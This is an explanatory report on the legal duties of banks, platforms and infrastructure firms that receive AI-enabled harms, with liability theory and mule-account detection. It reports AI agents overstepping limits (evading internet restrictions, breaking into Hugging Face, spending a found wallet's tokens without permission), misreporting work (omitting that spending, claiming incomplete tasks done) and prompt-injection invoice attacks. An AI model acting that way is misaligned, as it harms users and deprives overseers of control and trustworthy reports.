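# Legal duties of those who receive, host or carry harmful AI-enabled actions

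## Who is on the receiving end of an AI-enabled harm?

Harm done with artificial intelligence usually passes through other firms before it reaches the victim. Stolen money has to land in a bank account, a fake advertisement needs a website to appear on, and a cloned voice needs a telephone network to reach anybody. These firms are receivers, meaning banks, platforms, businesses and infrastructure providers that take in, host, carry or act on a harmful action they did not start. What they owe the victims depends on several branches of law, including payment regulation, negligence, contract and the rules on platform liability. Lawmakers wrote much of that law with human wrongdoers in mind.

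AI can contribute to a harm in two ways. A person may use it as a tool, for example to write a scam email or fake a celebrity's face, or an AI agent may take the harmful step itself. An AI agent is a system that carries out a task in several steps, such as ordering, paying or posting, with little human approval. The difference matters because a person still has to read a chatbot's text and act on it, which is a partial safeguard, while an agent with access to a bank account can make payments without that safeguard.

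### The chain from developer to victim

The chain begins with the developer, the company that builds the AI model or agent. The deployer uses it for itself or its customers, and sometimes a separate user gives it instructions. The agent then acts, a receiver takes in what it sends, and a victim bears the loss.

The law of agency, which governs people who act on behalf of others, distinguishes between a principal (the person represented), an agent, and the third party with whom the agent does business. In *AI Agents and the Law*, Riedl and Desai (2025) argue that computer scientists have worked hard to make AI agents do what their users want but have mostly neglected the third party. They also identify a gap that engineering cannot close. A human agent who spends $150 when authorised to spend only $100 may have to pay the other $50 personally. Nobody can collect $50 from software, so the loss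 must fall on one of the people or firms involved.

Riedl and Desai distinguish the "errant tool", an agent that goes beyond its user's wishes, from the "bad tool", which helps a malicious user do more damage faster. Their example of an errant tool is a shopping bot that bought a dozen eggs for $31.43 after taxes and fees. Finder's *What happens to your money* (2026) gives a more expensive example, a trading bot that sent someone $250,000 instead of a small tip. Neither label fits well when an outsider takes control of an honest user's agent.

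In *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026), twenty researchers spent two weeks trying to make AI agents misbehave. The agents had their own email accounts and wide control of a computer. The study calls the person who sets up and controls an agent its owner, and anyone else who interacts with it a non-owner. Across eleven case studies, agents obeyed non-owners, disclosed sensitive information and were vulnerable to people posing as the owner. In several cases, an agent reported a task as complete when it was not. Because the researchers were trying to cause failures, the study gives no failure rate for ordinary use. The findings still matter to receivers, because an order or payment from a firm's own agent may not be what the firm wanted.

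### Platforms, counterparties and infrastructure

Receivers differ in what they do with the harmful action, and so in what they can see of it.

Platforms host harmful content. The standard case is a social network that displays a fake video of a celebrity recommending an investment. The City of London Police, the UK's lead force for fraud, describe a victim who invested after seeing such a video. The platform has access to the content and the account that posted it, but usually learns nothing about the money that changes hands later.

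A counterparty is someone who enters into a transaction, such as a shop that accepts an agent's order or a bank that opens an account for a new customer. The transaction gives the counterparty an occasion to ask who is on the other side.

Infrastructure providers, such as telephone networks, email delivery services, cloud hosts and payment systems, carry harmful actions or supply the services used to commit them. Microsoft (2026) describes a campaign that sent more than a million scam emails through a third-party delivery service. The emails, which showed several signs of generative AI, impersonated chief executives and asked their accounts departments to pay nearly $50,000. To the delivery service, this was one of the many large mailings it handles for customers every day.

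One firm can fill two of these roles. The bank that holds a criminal's account is a counterparty to the account holder, whose identity it was supposed to check, and is also part of the infrastructure that carries the payment. AI developers can become receivers too. When the British shoe brand Russell & Bromley lost its standalone website in 2026, fraudsters set up copycat shops, and a scam-checking service reported that ChatGPT was including some of them in its answers to shoppers. OpenAI was both the developer of the model and, much like a search engine, the firm that directed shoppers to the fraudsters' sites.

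The receiver of a harmful action can also be its victim, as Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, was in July 2026. *A rogue OpenAI agent robbed a crypto wallet to obtain funds* (Grigera Naón, 2026) describes how OpenAI's agents got around internet restrictions during internal security tests and broke into Hugging Face's systems. The agents reached private data and ran code on the company's servers.

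### How a bank transfer goes wrong

The receiver of a stolen payment is often a bank, a term that here includes e-money firms, credit unions and other payment firms. In an ordinary UK transfer, the payer gives her bank the payee's name and account details and orders it to pay. Confirmation of Payee lets her check whether the name she has entered matches the name on the account. Her bank, the sending bank, takes the money from her account and passes it through the Faster Payments system, and the receiving bank credits the payee almost at once. The sending bank knows the payer and her habits, while the receiving bank knows the payee's account and what usually passes through it, but neither sees the other end in full.

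In one large class of fraud, a thief gets into a customer's account and makes a payment the customer never agreed to. In an authorised push payment (APP) scam, the customer orders the payment herself because a fraudster has deceived her about who will receive it or what it is for. Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026), a study for the UK's Payment Systems Regulator, cites industry figures of £460.9 million in losses to APP scams over Faster Payments in 2025, out of £1.3 billion in total reported fraud losses.

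The money commonly goes to a mule account, which is used to receive and move on the proceeds of crime and is often in the name of someone other than the criminal. From there it may pass to a "second-generation" mule account, which receives money only from other mules, never directly from a victim. Each transfer makes the money harder to trace and recover, so it is important that the first receiving bank can spot the mule account.

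### An invoice with hidden instructions

*AI is Becoming a Fraud Intermediary. Are Payment Rules Ready?*, a December 2026 commentary by Arzu Abbasova for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), describes a hypothetical case that involves all these parties. A very small business lets an AI agent settle routine invoices below £1,000. A fraudster emails it an invoice containing hidden instructions for the agent to send the money to a different account. Planting instructions in material that an AI system will read is called prompt injection. The agent makes the payment, though the owner of the business has clicked on nothing malicious and never looked at the payment. Abbasova's example ends there, but suppose also that the new account is a mule account and that the money has left it by the evening.

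The developer was not involved in this payment, but it could have tested how readily its agent obeys instructions hidden in a document. The business was both the deployer and the victim. It could have compared the new payment details with the ones it had paid before, or limited the agent to suppliers whose details a person had verified. The email provider carried the invoice and could have checked it for text that a human reader cannot see.

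The sending bank could have noticed that this was a first payment to an unfamiliar account, and perhaps that the name did not match, although a name warning does little good if the agent ignores it and no person reads it. The receiving bank could have checked the mule account's age, its holder, and whether money tended to leave as soon as it arrived. The real supplier, who was still unpaid, was probably the last to notice.

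There were several chances to stop the payment, but most were weak. A transfer of a few hundred pounds does not stand out to any bank. It is also uncertain whether the owner can get a refund, because UK payment rules are written for human decision-makers and do not settle whether this counts as a scam that qualifies for one.

### What has already happened

Criminals are trying to manipulate AI agents with hidden instructions. *Prompt Injection Goes After the Inbox* (Trent, 2026) describes an email campaign that the security firm Sublime Security observed on 22 October 2026. The messages carried invoices for about $88,000, typically went to financial controllers, and contained instructions that an email agent could read but a person could not see. Each message could work by deceiving the controller or by getting the agent to obey the hidden instructions. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content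 Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that a few months earlier the security company Zscaler found websites with hidden text meant to steer visiting agents into making cryptocurrency payments. These reports show that such attempts occur, but they don't establish how often they succeed.

Agents have also caused trouble with no fraudster involved. In June 2026 OpenAI asked an internal research model to update a cryptocurrency trading app and run its code on a test network, where transactions carry fees in test tokens. The model had no tokens and no permission to spend any. Grigera Naón reports that it searched for wallets whose recovery phrases (in effect, their passwords) were public, found one with enough tokens, and used it to pay the fees. The model left the spending out of its final report. The tokens had little real-world value, so the financial harm was slight. The network receiving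 the payment would have had no obvious reason to refuse it, because the credentials were correct. OpenAI discovered this only on 25 September, during an audit of earlier runs.

OpenAI's public list of rogue AI incidents had reached 19 by mid-October. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) notes that the company rated two of the new ones critical and did not discover or disclose them until months after they happened. The list depends on what one company is willing to look for and publish, so it cannot measure how common these incidents are across the industry.

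There are official counts of AI-enabled fraud. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), which compiles complaints to the bureau's Internet Crime Complaint Center, lists 22,364 complaints with an AI connection and losses of about $893 million, roughly 2% of the year's complaints and 4% of its $20.9 billion in losses. Investment scams account for $632 million of the AI-related losses, and business email compromise, which includes fake-invoice fraud, accounts for only about $30 million. Losses from all business email compromise, with or without AI, were more than $3 billion.

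These numbers are based on complainants' reports, and the FBI acknowledges that many victims do not realise how far AI may have been involved. The true figure is therefore probably higher, perhaps much higher. The FBI also breaks the figures down by type of crime, with no separate category for payments that an agent made on a fraudster's instructions, so a business like the one in Abbasova's example could not be identified in the totals.

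The British count has the same weakness. The City of London Police recorded 956 reports in 2025–26 in which victims identified AI as a factor, up from 193 the year before, with losses rising from £1.2 million to £9.6 million. Some of that increase may come from victims who have learned to suspect AI. Interpol's much larger estimate of $442 billion in global losses for 2025, reported by Zawya, covers all financial fraud, with or without AI.

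### Four kinds of duty

Whether a receiver must pay for the harm depends on the kind of duty it is under. Negligence is liability for carelessness. The claimant has to show that the receiver owed her a duty of care, that it took less care than a reasonable firm would have, and that this failure caused her loss. A receiving bank that overlooked an account that was emptied every evening may well have been careless, but the owner of the small business would still have to persuade a court that the bank owed a duty of care to someone who was not its customer.

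Strict liability drops the question of care. If the event falls within the rule, the receiver pays, however good its precautions were.

Generally, only the parties to a contract can enforce the duties it creates. The business has a contract with its own bank and presumably with whoever supplied the agent, but not with the receiving bank.

A regulatory duty comes from a statute or a regulator's rules. The regulator can enforce it with fines or restrictions on the firm's business, but a breach does not automatically entitle the victim to compensation. Some regulatory duties do require firms to pay victims. Since October 2024, UK banks have had to reimburse eligible victims of authorised push payment (APP) scams up to £85,000 per claim, and the receiving bank bears half of the reimbursable loss. For the receiving bank, this duty works much like strict liability, because the bank owes its half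 whether or not anyone proves it was careless.

Some rules, especially those for platforms, apply only where the firm has actual knowledge, meaning it is aware of the specific wrong. This is a narrower test than asking what a careful firm should have known. A receiver that has paid a victim may also have recourse, a right to recover some or all of the money from another party. In the invoice case, the obvious party is the holder of the mule account, who may have no money left.

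## Why put a duty on the receiver instead of whoever caused the harm?

A thief who steals an invoice payment should repay it. One reason to make a bank or platform pay as well is that thieves are hard to collect from. They may live abroad and use false names, and they may have spent the money by the time the police find them.

Lawyers and economists developed the theory for car accidents, false company accounts and computer viruses, long before AI agents existed. Before the 1960s, the only economic question that seemed relevant to accidents was how best to compensate the victims, according to *The Costs of Accidents*, a reassessment of the legal scholar Guido Calabresi's work. Calabresi and the economist Ronald Coase turned attention to how the law could reduce harm at the lowest cost.

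### The cheapest cost avoider

Calabresi and Melamed (1972), in *Property Rules, Liability Rules, and Inalienability*, want the law to produce the lowest total of two costs: the cost of accidents and the cost of avoiding them. By that measure it is wasteful to spend more on a precaution than the harm it prevents, and equally wasteful to suffer a harm that a cheaper precaution would have stopped. Their argument has five steps:

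1. The law should encourage informed choices between a benefit and its cost to society, and between a harm and the cost of avoiding it.
2. If it is uncertain whether an activity is worth its cost, the cost should fall on whoever is best placed to make that comparison.
3. For accidents and pollution, this suggests the party that can avoid the cost most cheaply, now known as the cheapest cost avoider.
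4. If nobody knows who that is, the cost should fall on the party that can most easily bargain with the others and pay the right one to take precautions.
5. Bargaining has costs of its own, so lawmakers must often decide whether a market or a fixed rule will come closer to the best result.

None of the steps mentions blame.

In Abbasova's case of the invoice with hidden instructions, the third step gives no obvious answer. The owner could have phoned the supplier to confirm the new account details, which takes only a few minutes, but she bought the agent to save that time. The developer could have trained the agent to ignore such instructions, and that one improvement would protect every customer. In *Position*, Pan, Swaroop and colleagues ask who is best able to prevent harms by AI agents, and answer with steps that developers can take.

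A duty on the developer works better for the victim's AI agent than for the criminal's tools. A fraudster may have written a fake invoice with a modified open-weight model, whose internal parameters anyone can download and alter. The developer cannot recall that copy or repair its safeguards. The bank that receives the payment can look for signs of fraud without touching the model, because a mule account (one used to move stolen money) that empties every evening looks much the same whether a person or a machine wrote the invoice. Closing the account also protects the next people who would have been tricked into paying into it.

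The fourth step also favours putting the cost on banks. The owner cannot pay a bank she has no dealings with to watch an account she does not know about, whereas banks already deal with one another under the rules of a shared payment system.

Calabresi and Melamed consider preferences about the distribution of wealth and other reasons of justice as well as efficiency. A legislature might make banks pay simply because they can absorb a loss that would ruin a small business. That is a respectable reason, but it is unrelated to prevention, so it would apply even to a bank that could not have prevented the loss.

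### Wrongdoers beyond the law's reach

Lichtman and Posner (2004), in *Holding Internet Service Providers Accountable*, argue that providers should bear some responsibility for the worms and viruses that pass through their networks. They begin with a case where such liability would be unnecessary. Suppose a shop's delivery driver is easy to identify and can pay for any accident. If inspecting the van every morning is worthwhile, the driver and the shop will agree to do it, and they can use wages or an indemnity to settle who carries the remaining risk. It then makes little difference whether the law holds the shop liable.

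Whether a shop or its driver is liable for an accident matters a great deal if the driver has no money, no witness can identify the driver, or the parties cannot bargain. If only the driver were liable, the shop could save money by hiring penniless drivers and leaving them with the accident bills.

Unlike the solvent driver, a foreign fraudster using a modified open-weight model is likely to be hard to find and hard to collect damages from. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (Krook, 2026) describes other cases, where it is unclear which person to blame. An agent might commit a crime while pursuing a lawful goal, or act for an anonymous user. A team of agents might use a gig-work site to hire people who do not realise they are helping with a crime. Krook proposes holding users, hired helpers and developers responsible, partly through strict liability. That works only if someone can find them and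 they can pay. The gig-work site and the firm that processes the helpers' wages are usually easier to find.

The argument for putting a duty on the receiver is much weaker when an honest customer's agent makes a mistake. If a shopping bot orders the wrong thing, the shop normally knows who the customer is, the customer can normally pay, and their contract can settle who bears the cost. Lichtman and Posner concede something similar about careless computer users, who are easy to trace and could usually pay for their small share of the damage, though suing each of them might cost more than it recovered.

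Lichtman and Posner want a further reason to hold a particular firm liable, even when the wrongdoer is out of reach. One possible reason is that the firm has some control over the harm. An internet provider can compare a subscriber's traffic with the usual pattern, much as a bank detects credit card theft. Another is that liability can reduce what economists call a firm's activity level, which is how much risky business it does. A retailer that cannot make its drivers any safer might still have to pay for their accidents, so that delivery prices reflect the accidents and customers order less. Lichtman and Posner give this reason little weight for internet providers, since each new subscriber brings benefits to other people as well as risks.

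They do not think control or activity level is enough on its own to justify a duty. A telephone company could catch more crank callers by monitoring calling patterns, but doing so would invade its customers' privacy and interfere with many legitimate calls. Fraudsters with cloned voices do more damage than crank callers, which strengthens the case for monitoring, but it would invade privacy just as much.

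A national rule also leaves gaps abroad. Lichtman and Posner imagine 199 countries with ideal internet security and one with none, through which criminals everywhere can route their attacks. They reply that domestic providers can still stop some of the attacks that arrive. Domestic payment firms can also stop some thefts, because a thief abroad who wants money through the UK's Faster Payments system needs an account that can receive it. It is harder to protect a victim whom the thief persuades to pay by a route the rule does not cover.

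### When a gatekeeper is worth having

Kraakman (1986), in *Gatekeepers*, asks when the law should impose liability on people who are not the main wrongdoers or beneficiaries but might be able to prevent the misconduct, such as accountants and lawyers whose clients commit fraud. Gatekeeper liability penalises these people for failing to withhold the cooperation that a wrongdoer needs.

One objection to this definition is that the gatekeeper did nothing wrong. Judge Frank Easterbrook took a similar view in *Doe v. GTE* (2003). Athletes who had been secretly filmed in locker rooms sued the companies that hosted websites selling the tapes. Easterbrook compared the hosts to a landlord or a delivery service and observed that the common law rarely requires anyone to protect strangers. Lichtman and Posner agree that the hosts should not have been liable, because the hosts could not easily have told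 the tapes from lawful videos. But they reject the comparison with rescuing strangers. They think a provider's duty is as ordinary as a driver's duty to watch for pedestrians she has never met.

Holding a bank liable is easier to justify when it carelessly ignored an obvious mule account than when it took every sensible precaution. *Beware of the Watchdog* notes that supporters of gatekeeper liability usually defend it by its consequences. For the careful bank, the defence has to be that payment firms should bear some of the cost of fraud as a business expense, and some people will find that unfair.

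Zittrain (2006), in *A History of Online Gatekeeping*, sets out Kraakman's four conditions for using gatekeepers:

- The misconduct is serious, and workable penalties cannot deter it.
- Private incentives to stop it are missing or too weak.
- The gatekeepers can and will stop it reliably, whatever alternatives the wrongdoers have.
- Legal rules can get the gatekeepers to detect it at a reasonable cost.

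Kraakman also counts the costs to innocent third parties.

AI-enabled fraud meets the condition on deterrence fairly easily when the police cannot find the perpetrators. Whether firms lack sufficient private incentives to act is more open to dispute. A working paper introduced by Technology Liberation Front (2012) criticises Lichtman and Posner for ignoring the informal rules by which internet providers already police malware and punish one another's failures. If firms already do this, a legal duty may add little. But internet providers have their own reason to stop computer worms, which can slow down their networks. A mule account mainly harms another bank's customer, so the receiving bank has less reason to act without a duty to pay.

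Reliability is harder to achieve because a criminal whom one bank turns away can try the next. Huang, in a University of Chicago dissertation on law enforcement, points out that this can lead to too much checking. Each bank wants to look stricter than its rivals so that criminals go elsewhere. The rivals then become just as strict, and they all spend more than is worthwhile for society.

How easily a gatekeeper can detect harm depends on how much it can see. In the invoice case, the receiving bank never saw the invoice, and the email provider that carried it never saw the payment. *Multiple Gatekeepers* criticises earlier scholarship for assuming that a single gatekeeper acts on each transaction, when in practice several depend on one another. Huang notes that if they share liability, each may do less and rely on the others. Lichtman and Posner would let the victim sue any one of the responsible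 firms for the whole loss and leave the firms to divide it among themselves.

A receiver sometimes sees only part of the activity because it arranged its business that way. Lichtman and Posner give the example of a taxi company that puts each cab into a separate corporation, each of which then claims to have no control over the others. A bank that could link its records of related accounts but chooses not to deserves similar suspicion.

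*The Limits of Gatekeeper Liability* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2017) stresses how hard it is to show that gatekeeper liability does better than the alternatives, because the conditions are so demanding. Combined with liability for the wrongdoers themselves, it must deter wrongdoing at a lower cost than other arrangements would.

The effect of such a duty also depends on what triggers the penalty. Huang considers gatekeepers who must block misconduct but pay only when the authorities catch the wrongdoer. If the authorities catch fewer offenders and punish them more severely, these gatekeepers have less reason to act, because fewer of their failures are discovered. A duty to refund scam victims avoids that weakness because the bank must pay when a victim makes a valid claim, even if no one catches the thief.

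### What a share of the loss buys

Suppose a fraud check would cost a receiving bank £3m a year and prevent £5m of losses. Society gains £2m if the bank buys it. But the bank compares the £3m with its own savings, which depend on how much of the loss it would otherwise have paid.

| Share of losses the bank bears | Yearly saving from the check | Buys it at £3m? | Buys it at £2m? |
|---|---|---|---|
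| None | £0 | No | No |
| Half | £2.5m | No | Yes |
| All | £5m | Yes | Yes |

The bank buys the check when its share of the losses prevented exceeds the cost. If the check prevents £5m of losses, the bank will buy it at £3m only if it bears more than 60% of the losses, and at £2m only if it bears more than 40%. A bank that bears half will therefore buy only checks that prevent more than twice what they cost. The UK rules assign the receiving bank half of the reimbursable loss, so it still has reason to refuse some checks that would save society more than they cost.

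Bargaining could fill that gap. If the sending banks bear the other half, the check saves them £2.5m as well, so they would gain by contributing slightly more than the missing £500,000. One large sending bank might do so, but if there were dozens, each would prefer the others to pay, which is the kind of bargaining problem Calabresi and Melamed had in mind.

Putting the whole loss on the receiving bank would solve this problem, but the sending bank would then save nothing by preventing losses. Suppose a sending bank could prevent £3m of losses by spending £1m on better warnings. If it bore half the losses, it would save £1.5m, so it would pay for the warnings. It would not pay for them if it bore none of the losses.

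Customers may also take less care when someone else pays for the harm, and so may the developers and deployers of AI agents. Lichtman and Posner accept that making one party liable nearly always weakens another's incentive to take care. They would adjust the liability to account for this, for example by dividing the loss according to how careless each party was, or by excusing the provider when the victim was careless.

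### Knowledge, care or strict liability

In the example, the bank pays its share of every loss. Many rules make a receiver pay only in certain circumstances, and those circumstances affect which precautions it has a financial reason to take.

An actual-knowledge rule, which makes a firm liable only for wrongs it knows about, encourages firms to respond quickly to clear complaints. But it also rewards them for not checking, since they then learn of fewer wrongs. If a bank searches for mule accounts, it gives future claimants evidence that it knew about them, but if it waits for a complaint, the money may already be gone.

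American defamation law once gave online services a reason not to filter their users' posts at all, as Lichtman and Posner explain. In *Cubby v. CompuServe* (1991), the court treated an online service as a passive distributor, like a bookshop, which was not liable unless it knew or had reason to know of the defamation. In *Stratton Oakmont v. Prodigy* (1995), the court held the service to the stricter standard of a publisher because it had screened its users' messages. Congress changed the law in 1996.

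One remedy is to make a firm liable for harm it had reason to know about, so that it gains nothing by avoiding that knowledge. Lichtman and Posner cite an appeals court's 2003 remark that a service cannot gain immunity by using encryption to avoid learning of its users' unlawful purposes.

A negligence rule, which requires reasonable care, applies that approach more generally. If a court knows the figures, it will find a bank careless for refusing a check that costs £3m and prevents £5m of losses. The bank will then pay for the check, because it would owe the full £5m if it refused. But the court has to know the figures, and the bank understands its own systems far better than a judge does. The bank may also keep fewer records, so that nobody can prove what it missed. Lichtman and Posner suggest making the firm prove that its precautions were adequate, or treating the failure to keep records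 as a wrong in itself.

A negligence rule does little to limit how much of an activity people do. Steven Shavell's *Strict Liability Versus Negligence* explains that people who take due care don't have to pay for accidents, so they will keep doing more of an activity until it brings them no further benefit. Society would be better off if they stopped earlier, when the benefit of doing more only just covers the losses from the extra accidents. A payment firm that opens accounts in minutes and makes every reasonable check might still open too many, because other people bear the remaining fraud losses.

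Strict liability does put those losses into the firm's accounts. The firm then gains from any measure that reduces them, including one that no court would have thought to require, and the court doesn't have to decide what the firm should have done. Lichtman and Posner think not having to decide this helps to explain why employers are usually strictly liable for their workers' accidents. But the firm may have to pay for a fraud it could not have prevented, and it can reduce its bill simply by serving fewer people.

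### Why receivers may refuse too many people

A fraud check that costs £3m and prevents £5m of fraud losses may also freeze honest customers' accounts. If the freezes cost those customers more than £2m, the check does more harm than good, but a bank that bears all the fraud losses and none of the customers' costs will still buy it.

A bank rarely knows for certain which customers are honest. In the economic model that The Laboratorium (2023) describes, a platform knows only the probability that a piece of content is harmful, and can remove it, leave it up or pay to find out. The bank faces a similar choice. Suppose it earns £30 a year from an account, sees a 1% chance that the account will receive £8,000 of stolen money, and would have to bear half of that loss. Its expected loss is £40, so it does better to close the account, even though ninety-nine of every hundred such customers are honest.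 The bank's calculation leaves out what the account is worth to those customers. A conclusive investigation would be worth paying for only if it cost less than about £30.

Hamdani's *Who's Liable for Cyberwrongs?* makes the same point about internet providers, whose interests differ from those of their users, and concludes that full liability would lead to excessive censorship. Lichtman and Posner reply that sellers in competitive markets often gain little from one more customer. If that customer also benefits other people, they would have the government subsidise the service and keep the liability. They compare this to a restaurant, which must still pass health inspections even though it brings trade to its neighbours.

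The reply holds only if somebody pays the subsidy. The bank could instead charge each risky customer a little over £10 more. But Huang cites a warning from Hamdani's later work that higher prices may drive good clients away if a gatekeeper cannot tell them from bad ones. The people banks consider risky often already struggle to get an account, and losing one can push them further into poverty. Huang gives the example of banks that left Caribbean countries rather than carry the risk of money laundering there. A shop that cannot tell an honest customer's AI agent from a hijacked one might similarly turn all agents away.

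Huang suggests adjusting the amount of liability, or moving towards a negligence rule, when a gatekeeper's precautions harm third parties. If the bank's share of losses fell from a half to a third, its expected loss on the £30 account would fall to about £27, and it would keep the account open. But the fraud check would then save the bank only about £1.7m, so it would no longer buy the check even at £2m.

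## How does a receiving bank find mule accounts?

A bank that has to pay for fraud has a reason to look for mule accounts, but they are hard to recognise because their individual payments look like anyone else's. The bank has to judge the account as a whole, and it may have only minutes to act once the evidence is strong.

### From recruitment to cash-out

The receiving bank does not see how mules are recruited. *Proceeds of fraud* (2023), by the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the UK's main financial regulator, describes some mules who knowingly take part for money and others who think they have found a job or are helping someone in need. Some sell their account details to a "mule herder", who then controls the account. A mule who was already a customer may have honestly passed the bank's identity check years before being recruited. Criminals can also open accounts themselves, using stolen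 or invented names.

The bank has the most time to check a customer when they apply for an account, because no stolen money is moving yet. It can examine the identity document, compare the applicant's face with the photograph, search fraud databases, and record the device, location and address. The FCA found that some firms had accepted, for no clear reason, several customers who used the same device, which is a typical sign of a mule herder. A family sharing a tablet produces a similar pattern, so the bank has to ask why the customers share a device. Some firms also posted bank cards without checking whether anyone activated them, although that check is an easy way to test whether the customer lives at the address. None of these checks reveals what an applicant plans to do with the account.

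The account may then stay inactive, or look like an ordinary one, for weeks or months. During that time the bank has little evidence, but it can watch for a login from an unfamiliar device or place, or for a change in how the user types and handles the phone (behavioural biometrics). A mule account can have a long history of use. *Money-Mule Detection as a Relational Learning Problem* (Ahmad and Deodhar, 2026) analysed Indian bank records in which the median mule account had 1,196 transactions, against 1,987 for other accounts.

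When the first stolen payment arrives, the receiving bank can see the amount, the time and the account it came from, but not the phone call or message that persuaded the victim to pay. Checking the payee's name helps only a little. If the account is in the mule's own name, the fraudster can give the victim that name and an excuse for it, and Confirmation of Payee will report a match. Several failed name checks on one account would be a better clue, because they suggest people expected to pay somebody else.

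The simplest way to screen incoming payments is a fixed rule, such as flagging any account less than a month old that receives more than £2,000 and sends most of it on within an hour. The FCA found that some firms concentrated on outgoing payments and did not monitor incoming ones adequately, so they were likely to notice a mule only after the money had left. In a later review, *Firms' use of the National Fraud Database* (2025), the FCA found customers who, soon after opening an account, had received large deposits close to or above their stated annual income. Some firms had never asked about income, so they could not compare deposits against it.

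Many mules reveal themselves by sending the money on, which leaves the bank very little time to act. The 2025 review reports that funds often moved through networks of accounts within minutes of arriving. An analyst who opens the case the next morning can help trace the money but is unlikely to stop it.

Second-generation mule accounts are harder for a bank to find, because the victim can name only the first account. Some UK firms use a tool that traces the proceeds of fraud from account to account across Faster Payments. The FCA found that most firms investigated the tool's alerts about first-generation mules but were less responsive to alerts about later ones, even when the risk was clear. Some firms ignored alerts below a certain value.

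The last step is to withdraw the money in cash, send it abroad or convert it into cryptocurrency. *India mule accounts surge in fraud schemes* (2026) cites a report by BioCatch, a company that sells fraud detection, on "mule-as-a-service" groups that gather stolen funds and convert them into crypto. The bank sees a payment to a crypto exchange but not where the coins go next. Thailand has extended some duties to the exchanges. According to Baker McKenzie's *Thailand*, exchanges must suspend transactions when a government cybercrime centre tells them to, and treat people on its graded lists of mules as high-risk customers.

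Victims can give the bank more time by reporting quickly. The Week's *How gaps in banking system and policing are fuelling cyber fraud* (2026) describes a "golden hour" after a fraud, when a report to the police greatly improves the chance of recovering the money.

### Scoring accounts and the links between them

Fixed rules are easy to understand, but criminals can work out the limits. If a rule flags payments above £2,000, they can send £1,900. Lowering the limit catches those payments but also flags more honest customers. Machine-learning systems are meant to avoid this trade-off by combining many weak signs, none of which would justify a flag alone.

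Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Detection, Attribution, Narration*, describe one such system at OCBC, a bank in Singapore where they work:

1. The system calculates 280 measures for each customer, such as the ratio of money in to money out, or this week's activity compared with the past six months.
2. A model trained on past cases turns the measures into a score. The cases come from police seizure orders and analysts' earlier decisions.
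3. Customers who score above 0.8 out of 1 join a queue, with the highest scores first.
4. An analyst investigates and decides, and the bank uses the result to retrain the model.

In the model's first month of live use, analysts confirmed mules in 89% of the alerts they reviewed, compared with 61% under the old fixed rules. Monthly alerts rose from 211 to 302, so the number of confirmed mules roughly doubled, from about 130 to about 270. In tests on past cases, the model caught 82% of the mules. Those tests included only cases that analysts had already reviewed, so they missed any mules nobody had suspected, and the true figure could be a good deal lower.

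A bank can also use a graph to represent the links between accounts. In Ahmad and Deodhar's system, each account, customer, transaction, address and payee is a point, and lines join related points. Two accounts registered at the same address are two steps apart. The model passes information along the lines, so an account's score reflects its neighbours as well as its own history. This helps when a herder's accounts each look harmless but share an address or send money to the same people.

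Ahmad and Deodhar used five years of records released by the Reserve Bank Innovation Hub (RBIH), part of India's central bank. The records included 94,063 usable accounts, of which 2.6% were confirmed mules. In a test on 14,110 accounts not used in training, the model caught 337 of the 373 mules and wrongly flagged 68 accounts, or 0.5% of the honest ones. About 83% of its flags were correct. Three models given the same account histories but not the links caught between 222 and 236 mules.

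The graph model was less accurate than the best simpler model among the accounts ranked most suspicious, but more accurate further down the list. Of each model's top 100 accounts, the best simpler model was correct on about 99 and the graph model on about 92. Among the top 500, the graph model was correct on about 68% and the simpler models on about 56%. A bank with too few analysts to check far down the list might reasonably choose a simpler model.

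These results are weaker evidence about whether a bank can stop the first stolen payment. Ahmad and Deodhar gave the model each mule's history up to the day before the investigation ended, by which time much of the money may have gone. They also had to treat every account without a mule label as honest, so if the banks had missed a ring of mules, the model was trained to treat the ring's behaviour as normal.

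India's central bank has its own detector, MuleHunter.ai, but the available figures don't show how accurate it is. The bank's governor said in November 2025 that the system was detecting about 20,000 mule accounts a month and that nearly 20 banks had adopted it, according to Rediff's *RBI Governor*. RBIH, which developed the system, says it is more accurate than fixed rules. Neither statement includes an error rate, so it is unclear how many of the 20,000 accounts were flagged wrongly.

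### Why most flags can be wrong

Mule accounts are rare, so even a detector with a low error rate can flag mostly honest accounts. Suppose a bank has 10 million accounts and 0.1% of them, or 10,000, are mules. If its detector catches 80% of the mules and wrongly flags 1% of the honest accounts, it flags 8,000 mules and 99,900 honest accounts. Only about 7% of the flags are correct, and the detector still misses 2,000 mules.

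If the bank froze every flagged account automatically, it would lock out more than twelve honest customers for each mule. Investigating every account first would take more than twenty years, because OCBC's three analysts review about 100 cases a week.

The table shows how the result changes with the detector's error rates. The middle row uses the rates from Ahmad and Deodhar's test.

| Mules caught | Honest accounts wrongly flagged | Correct flags | Wrong flags | Share of flags that are right |
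|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1% | 8,000 | 99,900 | 7% |
| 90% | 0.5% | about 9,000 | about 49,500 | 15% |
| 80% | 0.1% | 8,000 | 9,990 | 44% |

In Ahmad and Deodhar's test, 83% of the accounts their model flagged were mules, because mules were 26 times as common there as at the imaginary bank. With the same error rates, about 15% of the accounts it flagged at the bank would be mules. Reducing wrong flags would raise that share more than catching a few more mules would, but the bank would have to cut wrong flags to about 0.08% of honest accounts for half of its flags to be right.

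Judging single payments is harder still. The Payment Systems Regulator's *2024 APP scam performance data* (2026) lists the twenty firms with the highest rates of incoming scam payments between January and early October 2024. The large banks on the list received between 41 and 119 scam payments per million. If 100 in every million payments were scams, a detector with the error rates in the first example would catch 80 of them and wrongly flag about 10,000 other payments, so fewer than 1% of its flags would be correct.

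At a firm with a lot of fraud, most of the same detector's flags would be correct. Nearly 11% of payments into Guavapay, a small payment firm, were scams, so about 91% of the flags there would be correct. The FCA has since ordered Guavapay to stop taking new customers.

A bank can make its flags more reliable by acting only on the highest scores, as OCBC does when its analysts take about 100 of the 20,000 to 30,000 cases its model scores each week. But the bank then misses more mules. *Project Hertha*, a BIS Innovation Hub experiment with the Bank of England, measured this trade-off on artificial data imitating 1.8 million UK bank accounts. When a model using payment-system data flagged only the 500 riskiest accounts, 5% of its flags were wrong. When it flagged enough accounts to find 51% of the illicit ones, 73% of its flags were wrong.

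The bank can also match its response to the strength of the evidence. A high score might justify holding one payment for an hour while someone reviews it, but not freezing the whole account for a month. The brief hold may have to be automatic because stolen money can leave within minutes, whereas there is time for a person to decide on a longer freeze.

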